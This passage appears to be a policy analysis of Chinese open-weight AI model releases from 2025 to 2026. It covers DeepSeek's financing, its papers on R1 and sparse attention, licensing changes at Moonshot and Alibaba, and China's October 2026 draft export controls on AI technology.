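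Both groups are Chinese, so their investment would not have needed the clearance required for American capital. But they also compete with DeepSeek through their own models and could have used what they learned about its plans. Officials therefore had reason to screen them, as they did other investors. The leak of minutes from Liang's meeting with investors in May 2026 showed that this risk was real.

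DeepSeek completed two funding rounds in 2026, and Liang kept control, according to the Yicai report on its financing. His control limits what a minority shareholder, whether a state fund or a private group such as Tencent, could force on the company, and it is good evidence that no investor can simply order DeepSeek to stop releasing weights. Investors could still have a say through negotiated vetoes over particular decisions, which private companies rarely publish.

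The state needs shares less than a private investor does, because officials can already screen DeepSeek's prospective investors and decide whether its leading staff may travel. They could also obstruct a foreign purchase, as they did with Manus. A board seat would give them better information about unreleased models, but they can also ask for that information in a private meeting.

Outside investment could still make DeepSeek less open for commercial reasons. New shareholders may ask why the company gives its best product to competitors, particularly if they then sell hosted access to it for less. If DeepSeek began withholding weights, investor demands would be as plausible a cause as a government order.

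## Open releases after the travel limits, February 2025 to summer 2026

The companies affected by the travel limits for the most part did not begin to publish less, which suggests that the limits were not part of a general turn to secrecy. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai went on releasing open-weight models. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

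DeepSeek's first releases of the period came too early to show whether the travel limits affected what it published. On each working day from 24 to 28 February 2025, it published software it had used to train and run its models, including code for 8-bit arithmetic, for its memory-saving form of attention and for moving data between chips. This went well beyond the code it released in January, though outsiders still lacked the complete training program and the training data. The last batch appeared on the day the Wall Street Journal reported the travel warnings, so DeepSeek must have planned it beforehand.

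### The main releases

The table lists the most important releases after that. The entries for Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 are based on Meinhardt and colleagues, and "none noted" means they mention benchmark results in the developer's paper but no safety tests.

| Date | Model | Licence for the weights | Method paper | Safety results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Two weeks later | None noted |
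| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | MIT with an added condition | Two and a half weeks later | A section of the paper |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | MIT | A week and a half later | None noted |
| September 2025 | R1, in *Nature* | MIT, since January | Peer-reviewed | A 12-page report |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | MIT | With the weights | None in the paper |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 (preview) | MIT | With the weights | None in the paper |
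| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own terms | With the weights | A US–UK government test of hacking ability |

Developers made many smaller releases in between. Moonshot's K2.7-Code, published on 12 June 2026, was the fifth K2 release in under a year, according to Crypto Briefing's *Moonshot AI Ships Kimi K2.7-Code, an Open-Weight Coding Model*. Alibaba released weights for Qwen3.5 in February 2026, and Z.ai's series reached GLM 5.2, which Webster counts as openly distributed.

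Chinese developers left out safety results more often than anything else in their open releases. The travel limits are unlikely to be the reason, because DeepSeek published no safety report with R1 in January 2025, before the limits.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also kept publishing after May 2026, when agencies began to require approval for foreign trips. Moonshot released K2.7-Code and K3, and DeepSeek updated both V4 models. These releases are weaker evidence than those of 2025. A large model takes months to prepare, so a policy change in May might not affect what a lab publishes until the autumn or later.

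### What peer review added to R1

*Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper on 17 September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. DeepSeek added technical details and safety information in response to the referees.

The new material included R1's training cost. DeepSeek reported 101,000 chip-hours on H800s for R1-Zero, 5,000 for preparing examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. At its usual assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, these came to $202,000, $10,000 and $82,000. R1-Zero accounted for more than two-thirds of the well-known $294,000 total, which leaves out preliminary experiments that DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a smaller model.

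The training details were probably more useful to other developers than the cost figure, since a rival could otherwise have learned them only by paying for its own failed runs. In January DeepSeek had withheld ε, the limit on each update, and β, the penalty for drifting. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version, give β as 0.001 and, for R1's first round of reinforcement learning, ε as 10. That limit is very loose, because it lets training keep rewarding the model for making a right answer more probable until the answer is eleven times as probable as before the update. The researchers warned that a low limit weakens the model and a high one can make training unstable. They also disclosed that R1-Zero's performance had jumped when they doubled the maximum length of its answers, at step 8,200 of 10,400.

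In DeepSeek's safety tests, the downloadable R1 model gave unsafe answers more often than the company's hosted service did. DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in each of 28 categories, from self-harm to cybercrime, in both Chinese and English, for a total of 1,120. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that 25.2% of R1's answers were unsafe when the model ran alone, compared with 22.0% for GPT-4o, 10.7% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9.0% for o1. The hosted service adds a filter that checks for risky keywords and sends suspicious conversations to V3 for review. The filter cut R1's unsafe share to 8.5% but raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 27.3%.

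The other companies' results included whatever filters they use, so 8.5% is the fair figure for comparing services. But someone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter. DeepSeek advised developers to build a similar one, which a person with bad intentions would not do. Guo and colleagues also conceded that users can retrain a public model to weaken its safeguards, and that better reasoning makes the dangerous plans it produces more workable. The 1,120 questions don't measure how workable those plans are, because they test whether the model gives an unsafe answer, not how much the answer would help a criminal.

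The referees also asked about OpenAI's accusation of distillation. DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that this rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure, but said other labs had got very good results with reinforcement learning alone. Those labs' replications are better evidence than DeepSeek's denial because they show that R1's method did not need reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though they cannot show what was in V3's training data.

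DeepSeek published only samples of that later training data. Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the company had "basically showed its hand". This is fair for the algorithm but much less so for the data. Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* objects to the limited safety evaluation and calls for journals and developers to require structured documentation of data.

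The byline also shows that at least one contributor to R1 was free to leave both DeepSeek and the mainland. It names the company's researchers, including Liang, and gives new addresses for several who had left. One had moved to Citadel Securities, an American trading firm, in Hong Kong. The paper does not date the move, and the travel limits may never have applied to this person.

### Sparse attention, a design rivals could copy

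*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gave competitors something more directly useful, a method for reducing the computation needed to process long texts. A language model normally compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Processing long documents or reasoning at length therefore takes a lot of computation. DeepSeek's method, called DeepSeek Sparse Attention, avoids most of these comparisons.

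The model first runs a small, cheap scorer called the lightning indexer over all the earlier tokens. It then applies full attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. The score of earlier token s for current token t is:

I(t,s) = Σⱼ w(t,j) · ReLU(q(t,j) · k(s))

Here k(s) is a short list of numbers that the indexer computes from the earlier token. The indexer has several parts, called heads, and each head j computes its own list, q(t,j), from the current token. Multiplying the two lists gives a match value, which is high when the tokens match. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and w(t,j) weights each head by its importance for the current token. For example, if two heads have weights of 0.5 and 0.2, an earlier token with match values of 3 and −4 scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.5. Another with match values of 1 and 2 scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9, so the model would choose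 the first.

In a text of 131,072 tokens, the longest that V3.2 trained on, full attention makes about 8.6 billion comparisons. Sparse attention makes about 270 million, one thirty-second as many. The indexer still scores every pair, but it has few heads and can work with 8-bit numbers, so each score takes little computation.

DeepSeek also explained how to convert an existing model. It took a version of V3.1, froze everything except the new indexer, and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the model's attention. Then it switched on the selection of 2,048 tokens and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion. In this stage the indexer still learned only to imitate the attention, while the rest of the model learned only to predict text. The two stages together used about 6% as many tokens as V3's original training. DeepSeek gave the learning rates and the number of steps,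 and published working code "to specify the details unambiguously".

It reported no substantial loss of quality, and in one outside test on long documents the experimental version scored four points higher than its predecessor. A competitor with its own conventional model could therefore follow nearly the whole recipe, but it would need its own long texts because DeepSeek did not release the ones it used.

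Competitors did use the design, including Z.ai, which built it into GLM-5, released in February 2026. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) combines the indexer with a technique that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), from the team behind the delivery company Meituan's LongCat models, cites both of DeepSeek's V3.2 reports. Researchers could also experiment on V3.2 itself because they had its weights. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tested versions of the indexer that need less computation and found that moderate reductions made no measurable difference on three long-text benchmarks, while the most extreme version lowered one score by 29.8 points. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a contest for AI-written chip code in which the design was a set task.

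*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that V4 applies the same selection but first compresses its record of earlier tokens. With a text of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its memory for earlier text. By publishing this method too, DeepSeek again gave up part of a lead in efficiency, which is what a lab short of chips most needs. That is hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping Chinese methods at home.

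### Openness narrowed for business reasons

Companies that held something back usually had an obvious commercial reason. Alibaba gave away many sizes of Qwen but offered Qwen3-Max, a model with more than a trillion parameters launched in September 2025, only as a hosted service. Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider, so its free models can bring in cloud customers who then pay to use the strongest one. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, so they have less to gain from this arrangement.

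Moonshot kept its best model downloadable but changed the terms. Its K2 licence only required companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The K3 licence, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires companies that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months. The threshold counts all their revenue, not just revenue from K3, so every large cloud company would exceed it.

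The new condition addresses the problem that rivals can host an open model without paying the company that trained it. Seven providers were already offering K3 on OpenRouter when Willison wrote, most of them at Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Willison credited Moonshot with calling the model "open weight" rather than "open source" in its materials, but Fortune (2026) quotes a press release that calls K3 the company's most powerful "open-source coding model".

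Moonshot also delayed releasing K3's weights. It launched the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026, and Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) showed a countdown to a release on 27 July. Moonshot released the weights that day, along with a technical report and three pieces of training software, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. In August, DeepSeek also released an update of V4-Pro through the API first, with no obvious announcement. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, could not at first confirm that the weights would follow, but then added that they had.

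Delays this short briefly make a developer the only seller and do little harm to anyone else. A six-month delay would do more harm, because most customers would want a newer model by the time the weights came out. The gap between hosted access and the release of weights is therefore worth tracking, and outsiders can measure it to the day.

Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026. Any objections from new shareholders to giving models away did not stop Z.ai from releasing weights, up to and including those of GLM 5.2. The listings also made some information easier to get, such as the spending figures Epoch AI used to estimate the two companies' computing budgets.

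### Transparency scores and adoption

In the 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues, DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 and Alibaba 26. The researchers had not graded either company before, so these low scores are not evidence that either has become less open. The index also gives every item the same weight, so a company gains little from an unusually detailed account of one invention, such as sparse attention.

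Chinese developers look much stronger on measures of adoption. They accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation counted more models derived from Alibaba's than from those of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined. R1 alone had 10.9 million downloads by the time of the *Nature* paper.

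Download counts are a poor measure of use, however. An automated system may fetch the same file many times, while a company that downloads a model once can serve it to thousands of people. Counts of modified models favour families like Qwen, which come in many small sizes that hobbyists can afford to retrain. OpenRouter records actual traffic, but only from customers who choose its marketplace. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that nobody has complete data on use, since anyone with a powerful enough computer can run an open model. The figures are good evidence that foreign developers adopted Chinese models on a large scale, but weak evidence of exact market shares.

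### What the government said it wanted

Official policy in this period encouraged open release. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy and public services, with targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Free models that factories and hospitals can run on their own computers help meet these targets. The plan also encouraged universities to consider open-source contributions alongside publications when they evaluate academic work.

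Openness also had a diplomatic use. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 promoted open-source AI and shared development across borders, in implicit contrast to American export controls. When Moonshot launched K3 a year later, the Beijing Municipal Government celebrated the model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* before the weights were available.

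None of this committed the government to allowing every release. Webster points out that the phrase "open source and openness", which Xi repeated in a July 2026 speech, dates from a 2017 AI plan, before large language models existed. Webster also notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI call for equal emphasis on development and security. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign of an imminent change, but thought that a serious AI incident or national security threat could lead the government to restrict open weights quickly.

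### Models that nobody announced

Labs may have withheld models that they never mentioned, but DeepSeek's papers describe some whose weights it did not publish. For V3.2, it trained separate specialists in six fields, including mathematics, programming and online search, and used their answers to train the general model. DeepSeek reported that these specialists were at first slightly better in their own fields than models trained on their answers, and that further training closed the gap. It also built V4 from specialists.

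Outsiders know about these specialists only because DeepSeek described them. It could have left a stronger model out of its papers, or published one efficient design while keeping a better one private. In the V4 paper, DeepSeek estimated that V4's reasoning was three to six months behind the best in the world. That estimate applies only to the released model, which may not have been DeepSeek's best.

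## From private talks to draft export controls, June to November 2026

Chinese labs kept publishing weights through the summer of 2026 while the commerce ministry discussed with some of them how much access foreigners should have. Reuters reported in July, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that the ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the previous month, and that officials from the National Development and Reform Commission had also attended.

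Two of Reuters' three sources said participants had discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and more open. Only one said officials had discussed making any leak or theft of a company's AI technology an offence under national security law, and placing new restrictions on who could fund AI startups. Two said the scope was still undecided and the limits might apply only to future models.

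The proposal to treat leaks as a national security offence could have greatly increased the legal risk for engineers. When an engineer takes an unpublished training method to a competitor, the result is normally a trade secrets dispute between the two companies. The new offence would let the state prosecute the engineer, perhaps without first classifying the method as a state secret.

Later in July, the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was consulting major AI and semiconductor companies. The proposals covered advanced models, training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's summary of the report, *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Companies reportedly warned that tighter controls would slow them down and discourage people abroad from adopting their models.

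Reuters could not learn how any limits would work, but it pointed to a roundtable of Chinese legal experts in May. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of their proposals. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay inside China or remain unpublished. The experts had no power to make policy, so their proposals are better evidence of what officials could consider than of what officials intended.

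### Mythos and the American controls

Two of Reuters' sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic designed for cybersecurity professionals. The authorities feared that it could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of Qihoo 360, said that China needed its own Mythos. If a Chinese lab built one, the state would want to use it and would have good reason to keep the weights unpublished, because anyone who downloaded them could use them to attack Chinese systems.

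On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By early July Washington had lifted the controls on Fable, but Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations.

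Chinese officials could therefore cite an American precedent for almost any limit they chose, but it is less clear that they were reacting to it. The meetings Reuters described began at about the time of the American letter, but Beijing had already blocked the Manus deal and begun requiring AI staff to get approval to travel. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, gives only the first half of 2026 as the date when work on the new export rules began.

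### Both halves of Xi's speech

On 17 July Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that either side of the argument could quote. He offered four views on the international development of AI. The first, in Webster's translation, was to "persist in openness and common benefit, and drive innovation and development", and under it he called for encouraging open source. The second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment noted that "control" here means more than keeping an AI system from going rogue.

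Webster argued that the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. Some observers thought the speech's line about open source had settled the matter. Webster's reading is better, because the speech contained no rule that a company could apply to a particular model.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on the same date, 17 July, according to People's Daily. (Other accounts say 16 July, presumably because of the time difference with the United States.) Moonshot released the weights on schedule ten days later, almost three weeks after Reuters had reported the talks, so officials had time to stop the release if they wanted to. Whatever the ministry was considering in July, it had not yet banned publication of the strongest Chinese models.

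### How the export catalogue works

In October, the ministry proposed revising the export catalogue. China has two export control systems (Trivium China, 2026). The better-known one is based on a 2020 law and covers goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Beijing has used it to restrict exports of critical minerals during trade disputes with the United States. The catalogue belongs to a less prominent system, in operation since 2001, that covers civilian know-how, licensing and technical transfers.

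Chinese regulations define a technology export as a transfer from China to another country through trade, investment, or economic and technological cooperation. According to the ministry's answers, translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, nobody may export a technology in the prohibited part of the catalogue. A company needs a licence to export one in the restricted part. It can freely export technologies that aren't in the catalogue, but must still register the contract. The catalogue does not explain how officials decide whether to grant a licence, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation. Other laws and regulations cover those decisions.

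The ministry has revised the list several times. In December 2022 it proposed deleting 32 entries, amending 36 and adding 7, which would have shortened the list to 139. Announcement No. 57 put a revised list into force on 21 December 2023, nearly eleven months after the comment period had closed. Announcement No. 28 made further changes in July 2025, including the addition of methods for making battery materials. A draft of those changes, posted by the Changzhou city commerce bureau, defined one material by its density under a set pressure, its capacity and its efficiency on first charging.

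The ministry already tended to control a technology only above a numerical threshold. In October it applied the same approach to AI models, which are harder to measure than battery powder.

### What Announcement No. 48 proposed

The commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), on 16 October 2026. It proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. An annex contains the detailed criteria. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in the magazine 南风窗, sets out those for models and agents. The table combines Rong's account with those of Yuyuan Tantian, the ministry and *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026).

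| Area | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on core data and then offered as a service | Models trained on important data and then offered as a service; models that meet any one of three tests of scale or rank |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set levels of planning, teamwork or tool use |
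| Chips and clusters | None | Design of AI chips, including stacked ones; fast links between chips in large clusters |
| Cybersecurity | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |

China's data law protects two tiers of data, core and important. A model trained on either would fall under the controls whatever its size, so a small medical model could need a licence even if a much larger chatbot did not. Chinese labs disclose very little about their training data, so officials would have to rely largely on what a developer told them.

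The draft controls restrict an agent's planning technology if it can split a job into a chain of at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the steps. Technology for teamwork between agents is restricted if it supports at least 60 agents at once, takes no more than twice as long as a single agent and reaches 85% consistency. Tool-use technology is restricted if it supports at least 200 outside tools, chooses the right one 90% of the time and succeeds 90% of the time when a job needs three or more tools together. All these percentages depend on the test tasks, which a developer could make easy or hard.

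The items on malicious code and software flaws are the most relevant to the worry about Mythos. The prohibition would clearly cover a program built to produce malware. It is less clear how officials would treat a general model that can also write malware, and the question will matter more as models improve. If they decided that such a model contained the prohibited technology, its developer could not get an export licence.

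### Three tests for a large model

The core technology of a large model becomes restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the ten best in the world.

A developer can estimate the number of training operations with the rule that Epoch AI used to check DeepSeek's figures:

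operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For DeepSeek-V3, the result is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one-thirtieth of the limit, and its 671 billion parameters are a third of the limit on size. If DeepSeek finished the same model under the new rules, only a place in the world's top ten could make the technology restricted.

Suppose a lab builds a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, of which 60 billion are active for each token, and trains it on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a ninth of the limit. But the model has more than 2 trillion parameters, so its technology is restricted regardless of its ranking.

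The limit on operations would rarely decide a case like this. To reach 10²⁶ with 30 trillion tokens, a model would need about 560 billion active parameters, fifteen times as many as V3. Mixture-of-experts designs keep the number of active parameters low. This calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, which for R1 took only about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's training. A lab that used far more chip-hours for reinforcement learning could reach the limit sooner, if officials counted those operations.

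Rong applied the criteria to real models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it among the world's top ten, so it meets the third criterion.

The third test is harder to apply than a fixed parameter count, because a model's rank can change from day to day and depends on who compiles the ranking, which tasks they choose and what competitors have just released. Several versions of one model might take one place or several. A lab would also have to judge a new model's rank before outsiders had tested it. Yuyuan Tantian presents the thresholds as a clear and uniform standard for companies, which is fair for the numerical limits, but a company near tenth place would still have to guess whether its model met the third test.

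The ranking test could also outlast the other two. As labs build larger models, more will exceed any fixed threshold, and officials may have to raise it. The top ten changes as models improve, so the ministry could keep controlling the strongest Chinese models without amending the rule, as long as they rank that high.

### Registration before the rules are final

One part of the announcement took effect at once. From 16 October until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register on a ministry website before it exports any of the listed technologies. The duty includes exports that had begun but were not complete. It applies in four cases:

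1. The company transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
2. It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The owner or actual controller of technology in China changes to a foreign party.
4. The ministry explicitly requires registration for some other reason.

The change-of-control case closely matches the sale of Manus. Rong argues that the affair helped turn case-by-case intervention into a system, and adds that Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and become independent again. The fourth case lets the ministry add further cases by notice.

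Open publication is not named on the list, but it would seem to count as licensing for use abroad, since the MIT License and similar terms grant rights to everyone, including foreigners. The required information fits a sale much better, because a company must identify the recipient, the destination country and the expected value of the export. A lab that posts weights on Hugging Face doesn't know who the recipients are and charges them nothing.

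Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's published Q&A on the announcement. For a lab near one of the thresholds, the safe course is to register. The exit rules in force since September give labs another reason to do so, because a breach of technology export rules can lead to an exit ban.

At least two labs, DeepSeek and MiniMax, registered. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that both had already gone ahead with their open releases and overseas licensing. If so, the process was fast. But the account has an interest in making the rules look easy to comply with, and it did not name the models, so outsiders cannot match the registrations to particular releases or tell how long they took.

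*China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* calls the two registrations an "approval", but the announcement only requires companies to submit information before exporting. It does not mention a review or a waiting period. In practice the difference between registration and approval may be small, because officials who learn of a release beforehand can call the company and ask it to wait.

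### What counts as an export

In its published answers, the ministry gave the general principle that an activity falls under the controls if it moves restricted technology from China to another country. The table shows how the ministry would apply this principle to restricted AI technology.

| Activity | Treatment once the catalogue is in force |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use a model through an API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
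| A small version of a model runs on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| A company installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence or similar easing |
| A company installs a restricted model on other computers abroad | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| A company releases AI technology openly | Export, with an automatic licence or similar easing |
| People use technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

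The ministry would also allow automatic licences when a Chinese company builds and runs its own computing centre abroad, has chips made there, carries out joint research with foreign resources or takes part in setting international standards.

The draft would let foreigners use any restricted Chinese model through hosted access, as long as the technology stays under the developer's control, whereas in June Washington required a licence even to let a foreigner use Mythos or Fable. Hosted access earns money, and a developer can end it at any time. Competitors can also use it to collect a model's answers for distillation, which the draft does not address.

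The July talks apparently covered much more than the October draft does. Reuters' sources described possible limits on foreign access to the best models, including closed ones, but the draft does not restrict closed models hosted on their developers' websites. The Dacheng lawyers Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, who took part in the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that the final draft reflected many of the companies' concerns and suggestions, and that some of the AI criteria had also changed over several months to keep up with the industry. Companies may therefore have persuaded the ministry to drop stricter limits. But officials may never have seriously planned to restrict hosted access, and Reuters' sources may have been describing one option among several.

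The October announcement otherwise supports the July reporting. The ministry confirmed that it had consulted the main companies, and the draft covers the models, training data and chip designs that the Financial Times had listed. The announcement does not mention treating leaks as a national security offence, but this does not show whether officials dropped the idea, because a catalogue of export technologies would be an unusual place to include it.

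The draft controls private transfers of closed models more tightly than open publication. If Baidu wanted to install ERNIE 5.0 on the computers of a single German bank, it would need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. If it published the weights for the whole world, it would qualify for an automatic licence. A ministry concerned only with keeping powerful models out of foreign hands would have done the reverse. The rule makes more sense if officials regard open publication as good for China and mainly want to watch private deals that give a foreign buyer something nobody else has.

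### Permission for a first release

The most important question for open weights is how the controls apply between the day a lab finishes a model and the day it publishes it. Rong points out that V4-Pro and the open versions of K3 and Qwen3.8-Max escape the new controls because they are already public. That reasoning does not cover their unreleased successors, because the announcement excludes technology that has "already" entered the public domain. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise places past open releases outside the controls and describes future ones as eligible for automatic licences.

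If the draft became final, a lab would have to apply for a licence before uploading the weights of the hypothetical model with 2.7 trillion parameters, because the model's size would make the technology restricted. If the licence really were automatic, the lab would file a form, receive permission and publish. The weights would then be in the public domain, and people could copy them, modify them or host them abroad without asking anyone in China.

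The ministry's spokesperson said automatic licences would "basically" let a company export as soon as it had filed. Xinhua repeated the phrase the same day. The promise does not appear in the main text of the announcement, which mentions only the exclusion for public technology. Other details are in the annex.

Officials could still delay or block a release. They might question whether the lab had trained the model on protected data, or decide that the model came under a prohibition, which no licence can override. They could also ask for more documents, or take a long time over a form that should need a day. A new model would lose much of its value during an unexplained delay of two months, and outsiders would know only that the weights were late.

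Research papers raise a similar problem. The exclusion covers methods researchers have already published, and the spokesperson's list of cases for automatic licences includes open-sourcing but not the first publication of a method in a paper. If a method comparable to DeepSeek's sparse attention fell within the restricted list, the lab that developed it would presumably treat the paper as part of an open release, but the ministry has not said that labs may do so.

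As Webster argues, officials could already stop a release with a private request, but the draft changes what a company may do on its own. Until October, a private lab with no secret work could apparently publish a frontier model without telling any export official. Under the final rules, doing so without a licence would be a violation. Officials would learn of each restricted model before foreigners could download it, much as the 2021 rule gives them early notice of software flaws that companies find.

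A published rule could also protect companies. A lab that has filed the right form and can cite a promise of automatic approval is in a stronger position than one with only an unwritten request to go by. How much this helps depends on whether the ministry sets a deadline and gives reasons for a refusal. The companies that Dacheng's lawyers dealt with seem to have had this in mind, since they now mostly wanted to know whether clearer operating instructions would follow.

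The catalogue, like the chatbot registration rules, would give officials little information about models that labs use only internally, even those far above the three thresholds.

### How routine the revision was

The ministry defended the draft as routine. Its spokesperson said that the catalogue had changed several times since 2001, that the new revision was not aimed at any country and that other major economies also controlled these technologies. The spokesperson called the list precise and limited, promised to remove technologies as they became outdated, and said that the great majority of AI technology would remain free to export. The ministry's stated concern was that AI tools for writing malicious code might reach terrorists or other hostile groups and threaten critical infrastructure.

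Chinese trade specialists supported this account in Global Times. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, argued that other countries restrict China's research while forcing it to give up technology, and that the catalogue keeps foreigners from "cherry-picking" its most advanced work. He gives a franker motive than preventing misuse, and one that also explains the restrictions on chip design and flash memory, which have little to do with malicious code.

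"Routine" accurately describes the legal procedure: the ministry used an existing catalogue, published a draft and invited comments for a month. The content is less ordinary, because the 2026 draft adds 40 entries, more than half of them in AI, while the 2022 draft would have removed far more than it added. The 2022 notice only asked for opinions, but in 2026 companies had to start registering before anyone had commented.

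Yuyuan Tantian contrasts the draft with American policy, which it accuses of sorting countries into blocs. The Chinese draft names no target country. But the ministry promised extra help for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body China has promoted, so a country's affiliation would affect its treatment under the Chinese rules too.

Outside specialists were wary without being especially alarmed. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Emirati newspaper The National, quotes several of them:

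- Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a Berlin consultancy, said that the scope was broad and would take time to assess, but that an export control is in most cases not an export ban.
- Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW Law Firm, warned that registration reaches well beyond ordinary technology sales to investments, intellectual property deals and company takeovers.
- Wendy Cutler, an American trade specialist, thought that the draft showed how fragile the trade truce between China and the United States was, and that Washington might retaliate.

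Cutler's concern came at a delicate time. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the two governments had recently agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and in September had set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trade officials also use controls as bargaining chips, and a draft suits this because Beijing can soften it before it becomes final. But Beijing has usually used the dual-use controls rather than this catalogue to put pressure on Washington, which counts against the idea that the draft is a bargaining chip.

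Rong reads the draft as the start of a stage in which China puts "technological sovereignty" first. That fits the treatment of takeovers and private licences but poorly describes the rules for open weights, which give the technology to anyone who wants it.

### After the comment period

Moonshot released another large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while the interim rules were in force. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. If so, it is above the 2 trillion threshold, which K3 had already passed. It is unclear whether Moonshot registered the release first. Either way, the interim rules did not keep a model of restricted size from foreign users.

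The comment period closed on 15 November, and six days later People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published its long, approving article on Chinese open models. The article says that developing countries can get frontier abilities cheaply from these models and that companies can still earn money from cloud services. It cites an industry ministry figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide. On OpenRouter, customers sent 119.1 trillion tokens through Chinese models in the week of 9 to 15 November, the 29th week in a row that these models ranked first.

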